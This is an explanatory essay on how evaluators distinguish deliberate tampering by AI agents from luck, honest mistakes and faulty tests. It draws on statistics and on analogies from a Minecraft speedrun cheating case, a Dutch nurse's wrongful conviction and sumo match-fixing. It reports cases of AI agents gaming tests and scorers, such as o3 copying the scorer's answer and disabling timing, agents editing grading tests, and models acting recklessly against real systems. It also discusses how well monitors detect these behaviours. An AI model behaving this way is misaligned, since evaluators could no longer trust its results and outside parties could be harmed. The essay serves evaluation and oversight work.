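# Telling deliberate tampering by AI agents apart from chance and error

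## Tampering, mistakes, faulty tests and luck

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that uses tools over many steps to reach a goal. It might run commands on a computer, edit files, browse the web or place trades. Its environment is everything it acts on, such as files, servers, markets, sensors and tests, plus the scorer, which is the program, model or person that decides whether the agent succeeded. Agents sometimes get a good result by interfering with the environment instead of doing the work. Companies and governments use agents' results to decide what a model can do and where to trust it, so they need to tell interference apart from luck, errors and badly built tests, which can produce equally strange results.

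An agent can pass a test it usually fails. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Moonshot AI's model Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network where the agent has to carry out a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average but finished all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts.

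The two institutes treated that run as a real success, and nothing in their assessment suggests tampering. But an investigator who had only the scores could not rule it out.

### Four explanations

An agent may simply have been lucky. Language models pick their words partly at random, so the same model with the same instructions can take a different route each time. An agent with a 5% chance of finishing on any one attempt has about a 40% chance of finishing at least once in ten attempts. An agent can also guess the answer. In many hacking exercises, the agent must find a secret string, called the "flag", and CAISI found that agents often tried to guess it from hints in the instructions. None of those guesses succeeded, but a correct one would have earned the same score as a real solution.

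An agent may also break a rule by mistake, without realising it. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, includes a borderline case. One task allowed only a small set of operations from a programming library, but models often used others. The scorer often failed to detect this, and the scores were very high. METR could not tell whether the models had learned to break such rules to raise their scores or had forgotten the instruction, and it left the task out of its tally.

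The test environment may also be faulty. CAISI found that someone had accidentally left a solution string in a configuration file of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and that agents had found it. An agent that reads every file it can open, as a careful engineer might, would find the answer without trying to cheat.

The remaining explanation is tampering, which means changing the environment or its records to get a result in a way the task did not allow. METR asked o3, an OpenAI model, to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The scorer computed the correct answer, then ran the program and compared its output with that answer. o3's program searched the computer's memory for the scorer's answer and returned it. It also switched off the step that makes the timer wait for the processor to finish, so it appeared to run almost instantly.

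Evaluators usually call behaviour like o3's reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. The name comes from reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for high scores. As METR points out, a model earns no reward for its score on an outside evaluation. The usual explanation is that it learned the behaviour in training, on tasks that looked similar.

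A single run can have more than one of these explanations. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a hacking exercise that had no solution because AISI had accidentally misconfigured it. The model under test wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems. The run involved both a faulty test and attempted tampering. A fault in the environment explains why an agent had a reason or an opportunity to leave the permitted route, but not whether it left or what it understood when it did.

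### Three questions

An investigator can sort a suspicious run by asking three questions in order:

1. Is the result abnormal?
2. Did the agent's actions cause it?
3. Did the agent know that the task ruled this route out?

The questions are ordered from easiest to hardest to answer. To judge abnormality, the investigator needs only the scores and some idea of what normal scores look like. To establish cause, the investigator needs the transcript, which is the record of one run: the messages, the agent's commands, their outputs and any visible reasoning. Knowledge comes last because nobody can observe it directly.

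Looking for abnormal results works well when scores have no ceiling. METR found some of its o3 cases by pulling out the runs with improbably high scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. This approach fails on tasks that an agent can only pass or fail, because a fraudulent pass gets the same mark as an honest one. It also misses failed attempts to cheat. When METR read all of o3's runs on the three groups of tasks where high-scoring runs had involved cheating, it found far more attempts, many of which had failed and received unremarkable scores.

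A suspicious act may also have no effect on the result. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, CAISI caught agents editing the tests used to grade their work. The scorer restores the original tests before grading, so those edits cannot explain a pass. On another benchmark, CVE-Bench, GPT-4o's conduct did affect the result. The task was to take a server offline by exploiting a particular known vulnerability. GPT-4o instead sent the server an endless stream of random data until it stopped responding, and the scorer recorded a success because it checked only whether the server was down.

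One way to check whether an agent knew it was cheating is to ask it. After one of o3's cheating plans, METR asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its actions were in line with what users wanted. When AISI asked models about their own cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time and often called it allowed, potentially because they had misunderstood the rules. Answers given afterwards are weak evidence in any case, because a model can recognise on reflection that a plan was illegitimate without having represented it that way while acting.

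Investigators can also read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers, but it can mislead them. Anthropic's Claude models broke into real third-party systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models regularly referred to the internet as a simulation in their reasoning. After a longer investigation, it withdrew that interpretation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

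Anthropic changed its assessment most in the case of Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic showed other copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident separately, and they were much more likely to read it as coming from a real system. It also re-ran the model from points within the incident, adding clearer signs that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged possible harm more often but carried on much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now calls this misalignment, specifically "biased reasoning" and recklessness.

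That finding makes the question about knowledge harder to answer, because a model that argues itself into a convenient belief against the evidence in front of it has neither plainly known the truth nor plainly failed to realise it. A separate incident involving Claude Opus 4.7 is hard to classify for a different reason. The model correctly recognised that its target was a real company, but wrongly assumed that the company was a permitted target because it shared a name with the fictional one in the exercise. It almost never checked that assumption.

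Some investigations end without a firm conclusion. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that targeted real people and organisations during a test in July 2026. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the task's scope, and nobody had told the agents not to deceive outsiders. AISI could not say when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world, or how far they believed the situation was fictional.

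### What evaluators mean by cheating

Evaluators who publish cheating rates do not all define cheating the same way. AISI counts any out-of-scope or rule-breaking action that pursues the goal through a shortcut the task should not permit. It applies the label "without necessarily implying deceptive intent". For its software tasks, METR (2026) similarly counts exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment, or using strategies the task disallows, to improve performance.

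CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, gives even less weight to the agent's state of mind. It counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, even if the agent broke no stated rule, and it does not try to judge whether the model understood or should have understood an unstated one. This covers what CAISI calls solution contamination, such as when GPT-5 found a published walkthrough of a hacking exercise online and submitted the flag from it. Looking up an answer changes nothing in the environment, so a run can be cheating by CAISI's definition without involving tampering.

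Researchers in "model forensics", the study of why a model took a troubling action, judge the action by what the model knew. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* defines a bad action as misalignment if the system knew it violated the user's intent and went ahead anyway, and as a mistake if the system caused harm without realising it. CAISI counts GPT-4o's flooding of the server as cheating, because the benchmark is meant to measure skill at exploiting the vulnerability. The forensic researchers would leave the question open, since a model could sincerely take "make the server unresponsive" as the whole assignment.

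Each definition suits its purpose. When the aim is to measure capability, an honest misunderstanding can make a score as misleading as deliberate cheating does. Intent matters when deciding how to respond. Suppose a model deletes the code that monitors it. If it was confused and trying to make the program faster, a simple filter that holds destructive commands for a user's approval should be enough. If it meant to escape monitoring, it would look for a way around the filter.

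The forensic researchers list ten alarming cases in which a closer look turned up a benign explanation, or at least a less sinister one. In one, Kimi K2 Thinking was asked to improve another model's general problem-solving ability, and it often copied the answers to the practice problems into its solution. It stopped when the surrounding software made it record after every turn whether it was at risk of doing this, and the researchers attributed the original behaviour to poor judgement. Because they chose the ten cases to make a point, the list can't be used to estimate how often suspicion is wrong, but it does show that an action alone is not enough to establish motive. *Model Incrimination*, the research paper on the same programme, therefore calls for agreement between independent experiments before anyone draws a conclusion about motive.

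A measurement can depend heavily on how evaluators score runs in which the model cheated. METR tried to estimate the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating runs as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Excluding those runs gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. The interval was this wide because the exclusion left several of the most informative long tasks with no data. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

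The variety also affects anyone building an automatic detector. *RH-Detect* (2026), which combines parts of eleven public datasets on reward hacking, notes that each source had its own labelling scheme. A detector that matches one source's labels may not match another's, because the two may differ on what counts as reward hacking.

### What a suspicious result is worth

An investigator needs a null model, a description of how results would be distributed if nobody had tampered, to call a result abnormal. A simple null model for Kimi K3 would give every attempt the same fixed chance of success, independent of the others. The p-value is then the probability, under the null model, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. If the chance of success is 1% per attempt, the p-value for one or more successes in ten is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. If the chance is 0.1%, the p-value is about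 1%. Ten attempts are far too few to tell those two chances apart, so whether the result counts as abnormal depends heavily on what the investigator assumed beforehand.

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed, assuming that nobody tampered. A p-value of 1% therefore doesn't mean there is a 1% chance that the agent is innocent, because the calculation doesn't account for how common tampering is or how well tampering would explain the result. The null model can also be false when the agent is blameless, for example if someone left an answer in a file by accident.

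The same confusion arises with monitors, the programs or models that read transcripts and flag suspicious ones. A monitor's detection rate is the share of tampered runs that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of clean runs that it flags. METR (2025) tested monitors on transcripts that people had reviewed, and the best caught 80% to 90% of the bad runs at a false-positive rate of 5%. Those figures may overstate how well the monitors work, since many of the bad runs came from models that METR had instructed to misbehave, often in obvious ways.

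A third number belongs to the agents and not to the monitor. The base rate is the share of all cases in which tampering occurs, before anyone looks at the evidence in the case at hand. METR warns against reading one off its own collection, which it assembled partly by searching for bad behaviour. Suppose that it is 1%, and that a monitor with a detection rate of 85% and a false-positive rate of 5% reads 10,000 runs:

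| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| Clean | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 580 | 9,420 | 10,000 |

The monitor flags 580 runs, of which 85, about 15%, were tampered with. The other 85% are clean. The monitor flags nearly all the tampered runs and only 5% of the clean ones, but there are so many more clean runs that most of its flags are false.

Bayes's rule gives the same answer in general form. Write b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false-positive rate. The probability that a flagged run involved tampering is

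db / (db + f(1 − b)).

The rule is easier to use with odds. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if there was tampering than if there was not. For this monitor's flag, it is 0.85 / 0.05, or 17. The odds of tampering are 1 to 99 before the flag. Multiplying by 17 makes them 17 to 99, which is again a probability of about 15%. The same flag would be right about 65% of the time with a base rate of 10%, and less than 2% of the time with a base rate of 0.1%.

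The monitor is still useful as a filter. A team that reads the 580 flagged transcripts will find 85 of the 100 tampered runs with about a seventeenth of the work of reading everything. METR used its own early detection methods to filter transcripts before manual review because their false-positive rates were very high. Being useful as a filter doesn't justify acting on a flag without that review, and how sure a team must be before it acts depends on how much harm a wrong accusation would do.

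Further evidence multiplies the odds again if it is independent. A second monitor with the same rates would raise the probability from 15% to about 75% if its errors were unrelated to the first monitor's. Two monitors built on similar language models will often wrongly flag the same odd but innocent transcript, so the second flag adds very little.

A likelihood ratio also depends on which explanation tampering is compared with. A perfect score is much more probable if the agent rewrote the scorer than if it worked honestly on a sound test, so it strongly favors tampering over honest work. But a perfect score is about equally probable if the answer was in a file the agent could read. The ratio for tampering against a readable answer is therefore close to 1, and the score can't distinguish the two, however improbable it would be under honest work.

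## Testing one suspicious record against chance

Luck is the only one of the four explanations that an investigator can test from the scores alone. The method is much older than AI agents. Investigators have applied it to the records of a video-game player who turned out to be running altered software, and of a nurse who spent more than six years in prison before a court acquitted her. The arithmetic is simple in both cases, and nearly all the problems come from what people assume before they calculate.

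### The tail probability

Suppose an agent has succeeded at a task in 10% of its past runs and then succeeds in 9 of 20 new ones. Under the same simple null model as for Kimi K3, with independent runs and a 10% chance on each, the number of successes follows a binomial distribution. With n runs and a success rate r, the probability of exactly k successes is

C(n, k) × rᵏ × (1 − r)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing which k runs succeed. For nine successes in twenty runs, that is 167,960 × 0.1⁹ × 0.9¹¹, or about 5.3 in 100,000.

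To find the p-value, the investigator adds the probabilities of all results at least as suspicious as the one observed, from 10 successes to 20. The total, also called the tail probability, is about 6.0 in 100,000. As before, the p-value is not the probability that the agent is innocent.

### Correcting for the search

Most investigators start with more than one agent or task. Suppose a laboratory has 2,000 pairs of a model and a task, each with 20 runs and a 10% success rate. It should expect 2,000 × 0.00006 = 0.12 pairs to reach nine or more successes by luck alone, and the chance of at least one is about 11%. If somebody noticed the nine successes because they were the oddest result in the whole collection, 11% is the right probability for judging how surprising that result is.

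People are bad at making this adjustment by intuition. In *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?*, a report for the Royal Statistical Society, Green, Gill and colleagues (2022) give the example of 1,000 events scattered at random over a year. The chance that a particular day gets eight or more events is below 1%, but the chance that at least one day in the year does is above 93%.

The Bonferroni correction multiplies the p-value by the number of tests, or equivalently divides the threshold by it. To keep the chance of any false alarm across 2,000 tests to at most 5%, a result needs a p-value below 2.5 in 100,000. Ten successes, with a p-value of about 0.7 in 100,000, meet this threshold, but nine do not. The correction is valid no matter how the tests depend on one another, though it can be stricter than necessary.

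A team that only wants a list of runs to read may accept a few false alarms. It can then control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged results that are due to chance. The usual procedure, from Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg, sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the kth with k × q / m, where q is the false discovery rate the team will tolerate. The team finds the largest p-value at or below its limit, then flags it and every smaller one.

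With 2,000 tests and q at 10%, the limits are 5 in 100,000 for the smallest p-value, 10 in 100,000 for the second smallest, and so on. A single pair with nine successes is not flagged, because its p-value of 6.0 in 100,000 is above the first limit. If two pairs each have nine successes, the second p-value is below its limit of 10 in 100,000, so the team flags both. Chance would produce only 0.12 such results on average across the 2,000 tests, so two are hard to attribute to chance. Unlike Bonferroni, this procedure requires the tests to be independent or positively dependent.

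Both methods require counting the tests, and people can often disagree about the count. An investigator who would also have reacted to a strange running time or a strange drop in cost has carried out more tests than the 2,000 on the list. The investigator can avoid this problem by using the first 20 runs only to pick the suspect, then running the agent 20 more times and testing only the new runs. Six or more successes in the new runs would have a p-value of about 1.1%, with no correction needed for the search. This method is easy to use with agents but not with a hospital, which cannot repeat a year.

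### Results that someone watches as they arrive

A p-value is also valid only if the number of runs did not depend on the results. An investigator who watches a live feed and raises the alarm when the numbers look bad violates this condition. Suppose the alarm sounds whenever the p-value is 5% or lower. For the agent with the true 10% rate, the chance of a false alarm is 4.3% if the investigator checks once, after 20 runs, but about 9% if they check after every run. The chance keeps growing as the investigator keeps checking, and an honest agent will eventually set off the alarm.

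Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, lets an investigator monitor an agent continuously. The investigator chooses two success rates in advance, say 10% for an honest agent and 50% for one that has found a way round the task, then updates a likelihood ratio after each run. A success is five times as probable at 50% as at 10%, so it multiplies the ratio by 5. A failure multiplies it by 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56.

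The test ends when the ratio crosses one of two limits. If the investigator accepts a false-alarm probability α and a probability β of missing a real change, the upper limit is (1 − β) / α and the lower is β / (1 − α). With α at 0.1% and β at 10%, the limits are 900 and about 0.1. Five successes in a row bring the ratio to 3,125 and end the test with an alarm. Four failures in a row bring it to 0.095 and clear the agent.

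Wald's test stops once it reaches a verdict, so e-values are better suited to a monitor that has to run indefinitely. An e-value is a non-negative number, calculated from the data, whose average under the null model is at most 1. It is like the money a gambler would have after starting with one dollar and betting against the null model at odds that would be fair if the model were true. A large e-value is therefore evidence against the null model.

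The likelihood ratio above is an e-value, since its average multiplier for an honest agent is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 0.56 = 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that an honest agent's ratio ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however long the investigator watches. Nine successes and eleven failures give a ratio of about 3,040, which an honest agent has at most a 1 in 3,040 chance of ever reaching. This is about five times weaker than the fixed-sample p-value of 6 in 100,000 because the bound holds even if the investigator can stop at any time.

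Watching 2,000 pairs raises the threshold again. To keep the chance of any false alarm across all of them to 5%, the total for one pair has to reach 40,000, which takes eleven successes in twenty.

The choice of 50% matters because, with these multipliers, the monitor's total tends to grow only if the agent's true success rate is above about 27%. If tampering doubled that rate from 10% to 20%, the total would still drift towards zero. Monitors can reduce this problem by splitting the initial stake among several possible rates.

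### When the baseline is wrong or the runs are connected

None of these corrections helps if the null model is wrong. If the agent's honest success rate has risen to 20%, perhaps because the developer released a new version or the evaluators allowed more time, the chance of nine or more successes in twenty is 1%, more than 160 times the original p-value. With a 30% success rate, the chance is 11%.

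The historical rate may also be based on very few runs. If "10%" means 2 successes in 20 earlier runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 1% to 32%. The right test then compares 9 in 20 with 2 in 20 directly and treats both rates as uncertain. Fisher's exact test does this and gives a p-value of about 1.5%, which would hardly stand out among 2,000 pairs.

Connected runs distort the calculation even more. Suppose the laboratory runs each batch of 20 on one machine, and in 5% of batches a file left over from earlier work raises the chance of success to 50%. In the other batches the chance is 7.9%, so the long-run average is still 10% and looks normal. But the chance of nine or more successes in a batch is now about 3.7%, over 600 times what the binomial model gives. In 2,000 batches, the laboratory should expect about 75 with nine or more successes.

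Statisticians call this overdispersion, meaning that the results vary more than independent runs would. Green and colleagues recommend models that allow for it, because nobody can list every factor that varies from one period to the next. An investigator with many past batches can check for it by comparing how much the batches differ with how much they would differ under the binomial model.

### The Minecraft speedrunner Dream

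Dream is a YouTuber known for playing Minecraft. In October 2020 he submitted a speedrun, an attempt to finish the game as fast as possible, that was then the fifth fastest in its category. Viewers thought the game was producing favorable outcomes more often than it should. This suspicion resembles those that arise with AI agents because it concerned the environment.

To finish Minecraft, a player needs up to twelve "eyes of ender", each made from an ender pearl and powder from a blaze rod. Runners get pearls by bartering gold with creatures called piglins, and rods by killing creatures called blazes. *Dream Investigation Results* (Minecraft Speedrunning Team, 2020), a report by the volunteer moderators who check such records, covers six consecutive livestreams by the runner Dream. He got pearls in 42 of 262 barters. The game's files set the chance at 20 in 423, or 4.7%, so about 12 would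 have been normal. He got rods from 211 of 305 blazes, when the chance was 50% and about 153 would have been normal.

The binomial tail probabilities are 1 in 177 billion for the pearls and 1 in 114 billion for the rods. The moderators called these estimates naive and tried to weaken them. They imagined an investigator, Shifty Sam, who wants to frame Dream, and asked how small a p-value Sam could have produced from honest play.

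Sam's first trick is to stop the data when the p-value is lowest. The moderators calculated the chance that honest play would reach a p-value as low as Dream's at any point up to the last barter or the last blaze. They tracked the probability of each possible count from one trial to the next, removing sequences once they reached that p-value. This stopping rule is far harsher than any Dream could have followed, yet it changed the figures by factors of only about two and five.

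Sam could also choose which streams to report. Dream had made 11 streams, which contain 66 sequences of consecutive streams. Sam could choose whom to accuse too, so the moderators allowed for 1,000 runners. They used the formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ, which gives the chance that a result with probability p occurs at least once in m tries. They applied neither correction to the rods, which served as fresh data because the moderators had looked at them only after the pearls aroused suspicion.

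| Correction | Pearls | Blaze rods |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 177 billion | 1 in 114 billion |
| Stopping at the worst moment | 1 in 82 billion | 1 in 21 billion |
| 66 possible sequences of streams | 1 in 1.2 billion | not applied |
| 1,000 possible runners | 1 in 1.2 million | not applied |

The moderators then had to combine the two final figures. They couldn't just multiply them, because the product of two p-values tends to be small even when only chance is at work. Fisher's method corrects for this by giving two independent p-values with product x a combined p-value of x(1 − ln x), which here is about 39 times the product. The moderators then multiplied by 10 × 9 = 90 to allow for Sam having picked the two most damning items out of ten. Ten items make only 45 distinct pairs, so this step too favoured Dream. The Minecraft Speedrunning Team's final figure was about 1 in 7.5 trillion.

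Most people instead read odds of 1 in 177 billion, which is the uncorrected figure for the pearls alone. PC Gamer's *Minecraft speedrunner Dream admits to accidentally cheating in record-setting run* and Vice's *Huge ‘Minecraft’ Streamer ‘Dream’ Embroiled in Bizarre Speedrunning Scandal* both gave that number.

The moderators also checked the null model by confirming the drop rates in the game's files and reading the code that generates its random numbers. They found no dependence between draws that could explain the results. Barters and blaze drops use separate generators, so a single bug was unlikely to affect both. A fault common to all copies of the game would also not explain why Dream's rates were well above those of other leading runners.

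Dream denied cheating and hired an anonymous astrophysicist through a consulting website called Photoexcitation. The astrophysicist's first report put the odds at 1 in 10 million. Part of the difference from the moderators' estimate came from the model. Runners tend to stop bartering once they have enough pearls, so many sessions end on a success, and the astrophysicist argued that this called for a different distribution. More of the difference came from the number of combinations of runner and streams allowed for, which was 66,000 in the moderators' analysis and a million in the astrophysicist's.

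After the moderators replied, the hired astrophysicist conceded several points in Photoexcitation's *Agreements with and Counterarguments to “Response of Critique of Dream Investigation Results”* (2021). One was that counting everyone who streams speedruns was too generous to Dream, because most of them would never have come under this much scrutiny. The astrophysicist revised the estimate to 1 in 100 million and now called the numbers "very strong evidence that Dream cheated".

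The two sides' estimates still differed by a factor of 75,000, though each side had made defensible choices about what to count, so the exact value of such a number means little. But no reasonable choice made ordinary luck a plausible explanation, and Photoexcitation's expert thought that discrepancies of a factor of 10 or 100 were unlikely to change anyone's conclusion.

Dream handed over some files from his computer, but they did not settle the matter. The moderators pointed out that he could have changed them in the ten days before the investigation began, according to Defector's *Let's Dive Into This Minecraft YouTuber Speedrunning Drama*. He told them he had deleted the folder that held his mods, the add-ons that change how the game works.

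On May 30, 2021, Dream wrote that he "HAD actually been using a disallowed modification" in about six of his streams. PC Gamer reported him saying that a developer working on his videos had put the improved drop rates into a mod he used for recording, and that he had not known it affected his speedruns. The logs had wrongly suggested that no such mod was running.

The admission confirmed that the drop rates had been higher than the rules allowed, but it left open whether Dream knew. The moderators had written that there was no way to manipulate the drops by accident during a run. That may be true of anything a player does inside the game, but it does not cover a mod that the player has forgotten or misunderstood. Months earlier, the astrophysicist had raised the possibility of an innocent modification. Counting pearls could not settle whether Dream knew, because the drops would be the same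 either way.

### The nurse Lucia de Berk

The odds that a Dutch court heard against Lucia de Berk, 1 in 342 million, were longer than those the astrophysicist settled on for Dream. De Berk was a nurse at the Juliana Children's Hospital in The Hague. After a child died suddenly in 2001, the hospital counted how many deaths and resuscitations, which it called incidents, had taken place during her shifts. Investigators added two wards of the Red Cross Hospital, where she had worked before. Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong (2010), in *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)*, give the counts:

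| | Juliana Children's Hospital | Red Cross, ward 41 | Red Cross, ward 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shifts | 1,029 | 366 | 339 |
| De Berk's shifts | 142 | 1 | 58 |
| All incidents | 8 | 5 | 14 |
| Incidents in her shifts | 8 | 1 | 5 |

Henk Elffers, the court's statistical expert, assumed that incidents fell on shifts at random. Under that assumption, the chance that all eight incidents at the children's hospital would fall in the nurse's 142 shifts is about 1 in 9 million. He multiplied this by 27, the number of nurses on the ward, to allow for having picked her out, which gave about 1 in 335,000. For the other two wards, the chances were about 1 in 73 and 1 in 14. He multiplied the three results to get 1 in 342 million, but said that this did not in itself make her guilty.

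The last multiplication was a mistake, which the Minecraft moderators avoided. *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case against the nurse* (Meester, Collins and colleagues, 2008) points out that it would make a nurse with an ordinary record in every ward look guiltier with each ward she worked in. If her p-value is about one half in each ward, the product after twenty wards is about one in a million. Applying Fisher's method to Elffers's three numbers gives about 1 in 1.6 million. That is some 200 times less extreme than the product he reported, but a judge would still have found it damning, and other errors in the case were larger.

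One problem was that Elffers used the same data to find the suspect and to test her. Multiplying by 27 was supposed to correct for this, but he could as easily have multiplied by the number of nurses in the hospital or in the Netherlands, and the data give no basis for choosing. Meester and colleagues preferred to leave out the children's hospital, where the suspicion began, and test only the Red Cross wards. Pooling the two wards gave a p-value of 0.0038. Keeping them separate, since one had many more incidents per shift, gave 0.022. (They used 336 shifts for ward 41, which Gill and colleagues later corrected to 366, but the difference is small.) Elffers had set his threshold at 0.001, so neither figure would have led him to reject chance.

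A second problem was that Elffers assumed every nurse was equally likely to experience an incident on a shift. Nurses differ in when they work, which patients they look after and how quickly they call a doctor, and an event was recorded as an incident only after someone had called a doctor. Gill and colleagues let the rate vary from nurse to nurse according to an exponential distribution. A nurse with de Berk's 201 shifts would then have an average of m = 201 × 27/1,734 = 3.13 incidents, and the chance of k or more is (m / (1 + m))ᵏ. For the 14 incidents in de Berk's shifts, that is 0.0206, or 1 in 49, compared with 1 in 3.8 million for the same pooled data if every nurse has the same rate.

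That figure of 1 in 49 is not the true probability either, because nobody had measured how much nurses' rates really vary. It assumes an exponential distribution, under which one nurse's rate is at least double the other's in two out of three pairs, though Gill and colleagues call this variation modest. The calculation does show that the tiny probability depended on assuming no variation at all.

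Finally, the counts were unreliable. According to *Data selection and confounding in the court case of Lucia de Berk* (2007), investigators counted events as incidents when they happened in de Berk's shifts and discarded others that happened in someone else's. There was no formal definition of an incident, and much of the data came from the memories of colleagues who knew whom the investigation was about. Gill and colleagues recalculated the figure for the children's hospital, assuming that de Berk's colleagues had overlooked a few incidents in other nurses' shifts. One overlooked incident changes the figure from 1 in 9 million to 1 in 1.1 million, four change it to 1 in 30,000, and eight change it to 1 in 1,900.

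Some of the medical evidence had the same flaw. *Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases* (2021) reports that several medical experts classified incidents as suspicious explicitly because de Berk had been present. Those incidents then counted as evidence against her.

A court convicted de Berk in 2003 of four murders and three attempted murders. In 2004 an appeal court raised this to seven murders and three attempts, and said it relied on medical evidence alone. But it required convincing proof of only one or two murders, and treated the rest as proved because so many incidents in one nurse's shifts seemed so improbable. This was still a statistical argument, although it no longer used numbers. Her exoneration depended on new toxicological evidence, which undermined the claim that she had poisoned the child whose death started the case. A court acquitted her of all charges in 2010.

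### What is left when luck is excluded

A very small p-value counts against the null model as a whole. For the agent, that model includes the assumptions that the historical success rate applies, the runs are independent, the records are complete, the test is sound and there was no tampering. Meester and colleagues argue in the nurse's case that an improbable outcome casts doubt on the assumption of interest only if someone has separately confirmed the others. The Minecraft moderators checked their assumptions by reading the game's code and comparing other players' results, but the Dutch investigators had little evidence that incidents were equally likely on every shift.

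Some clusters of hospital deaths have also had a cause other than chance or murder. Green and colleagues describe a neonatal ward in Toronto where suspicion fell on a nurse. Investigators later found that new artificial latex in feeding tubes and bottles could have been responsible. On a neonatal ward in England, a statistician worked out when the death rate had risen, and a neonatologist recognised the date as the day the hospital had changed its supplier of milk formula. On both wards, a change in supplies explained the deaths better than chance or murder did.

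The equivalent for an agent is an unreported change in its environment. Suppose that 1% of the laboratory's 2,000 pairs involve tampering, 4% involve an innocent change, such as a leaked answer or an unannounced update to the model, and the other 95% involve neither. Suppose too that tampering and innocent changes each raise the success rate from 10% to 50%. Nine successes in twenty are about 3,040 times as probable at 50% as at 10%. After seeing them, the investigator should put the probability of luck at 0.6%, of tampering at about 20%, and of an innocent change at about 80%. The result makes luck very unlikely, but an innocent change is still four times as probable as tampering, as it was before.

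In guidance that grew out of cases like de Berk's, the Royal Statistical Society advises investigators to list every plausible cause before they calculate anything. It recommends getting that list from independent experts rather than from the institution under investigation, whose managers may find it easier to blame an employee than their own staffing decisions. An AI developer investigating its own model and its own test has a similar conflict of interest. The Society also recommends blinding, so that the people who decide which deaths are suspicious don't know whether the suspect was on duty until they have recorded their conclusions. Reviewers of agent runs could likewise record their conclusions before learning which model or score prompted the review.

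Even then, the guidance treats an improbable cluster as a reason to look for other evidence. In 1988 an epidemiologist told a Maryland court that the chance of so many cardiac arrests among the nurse Jane Bolding's patients was about 1 in 100 trillion. The judge acquitted her because the figures showed that she was present but did not connect her with any criminal act. An unusually high number of the English doctor Harold Shipman's patients also died, and a first police investigation in 1998 found too little evidence to charge him. Police later found that someone had altered patients' wills in his favour, and that he had given healthy people lethal doses of sedatives and falsified their medical records to make them look ill.

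## Patterns in results that point to match-fixing

Testing a single record requires a suspect, and searching for that suspect weakens the evidence. Economists who study corruption often start with incentives instead, so they don't need to suspect anyone in particular. They work out where people would benefit from cheating and how it would change the results, then compare those results with results from situations where people would gain little by cheating.

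In an early example from 1846, Adolphe Quetelet found that the heights of French conscripts followed a bell curve except around 1.57 metres, the minimum for service. Too many men were recorded as shorter than that, and too few as slightly taller. Duggan and Levitt (2002), in *Winning Isn't Everything*, call this the first empirical study of corruption. The pattern suggested that some men had got themselves recorded as too short to serve, but it did not show which ones.

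### Sumo wrestlers who need an eighth win

Duggan and Levitt looked for the same kind of distortion in Japanese professional sumo. A wrestler in the top ranks has 15 bouts in a tournament, one a day. Eight wins guarantee a rise in the rankings, which determine pay and privileges, while seven bring a fall. The eighth win was worth about 11 places, and any other win about three. A wrestler who starts the last day with seven wins and seven losses therefore has much more to gain than an opponent with eight wins has to lose. This gives the two a reason to make a deal.

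Duggan and Levitt's study covered almost every top-rank sumo bout from January 1989 to January 2000, more than 32,000 in total. If every bout were an even contest, 19.6% of wrestlers would finish with seven wins and the same share with eight, but 12.2% finished with seven and 26.0% with eight. On the last day, wrestlers who needed one more win to reach eight won about 25 percentage points more often than expected, even when Duggan and Levitt compared those bouts only with others between the same two wrestlers. The excess was about 15 points on day 14, 11 on day 13 and 5 on day 12, and was not significant on day 11.

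These figures give an estimate of how many bouts were fixed. Suppose that the wrestler who needs the win always gets it in a fixed bout, and wins other bouts at the normal rate p₀. If the share of fixed bouts is s, the observed win rate is p₁ = s + (1 − s)p₀, so

s = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀).

With a normal rate of 50% and an observed rate of 75%, s is one half. Duggan and Levitt's estimate for the last day is also one half, if fixing explains the whole excess.

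Winning unusually often when a win matters most might not indicate match-fixing, because a wrestler with more at stake may simply try harder. To tell the two apart, Duggan and Levitt looked at the next time the same pair met. Extra effort in one tournament gives a wrestler no reason to do badly in a later one, but a wrestler who promised to return the favour has to lose. Wrestlers who had won when they needed to had a win rate about 10 percentage points lower in the next meeting than in the meetings around it, and the effect was gone by the meeting after that. There was no such drop for wrestlers who had needed the win and lost.

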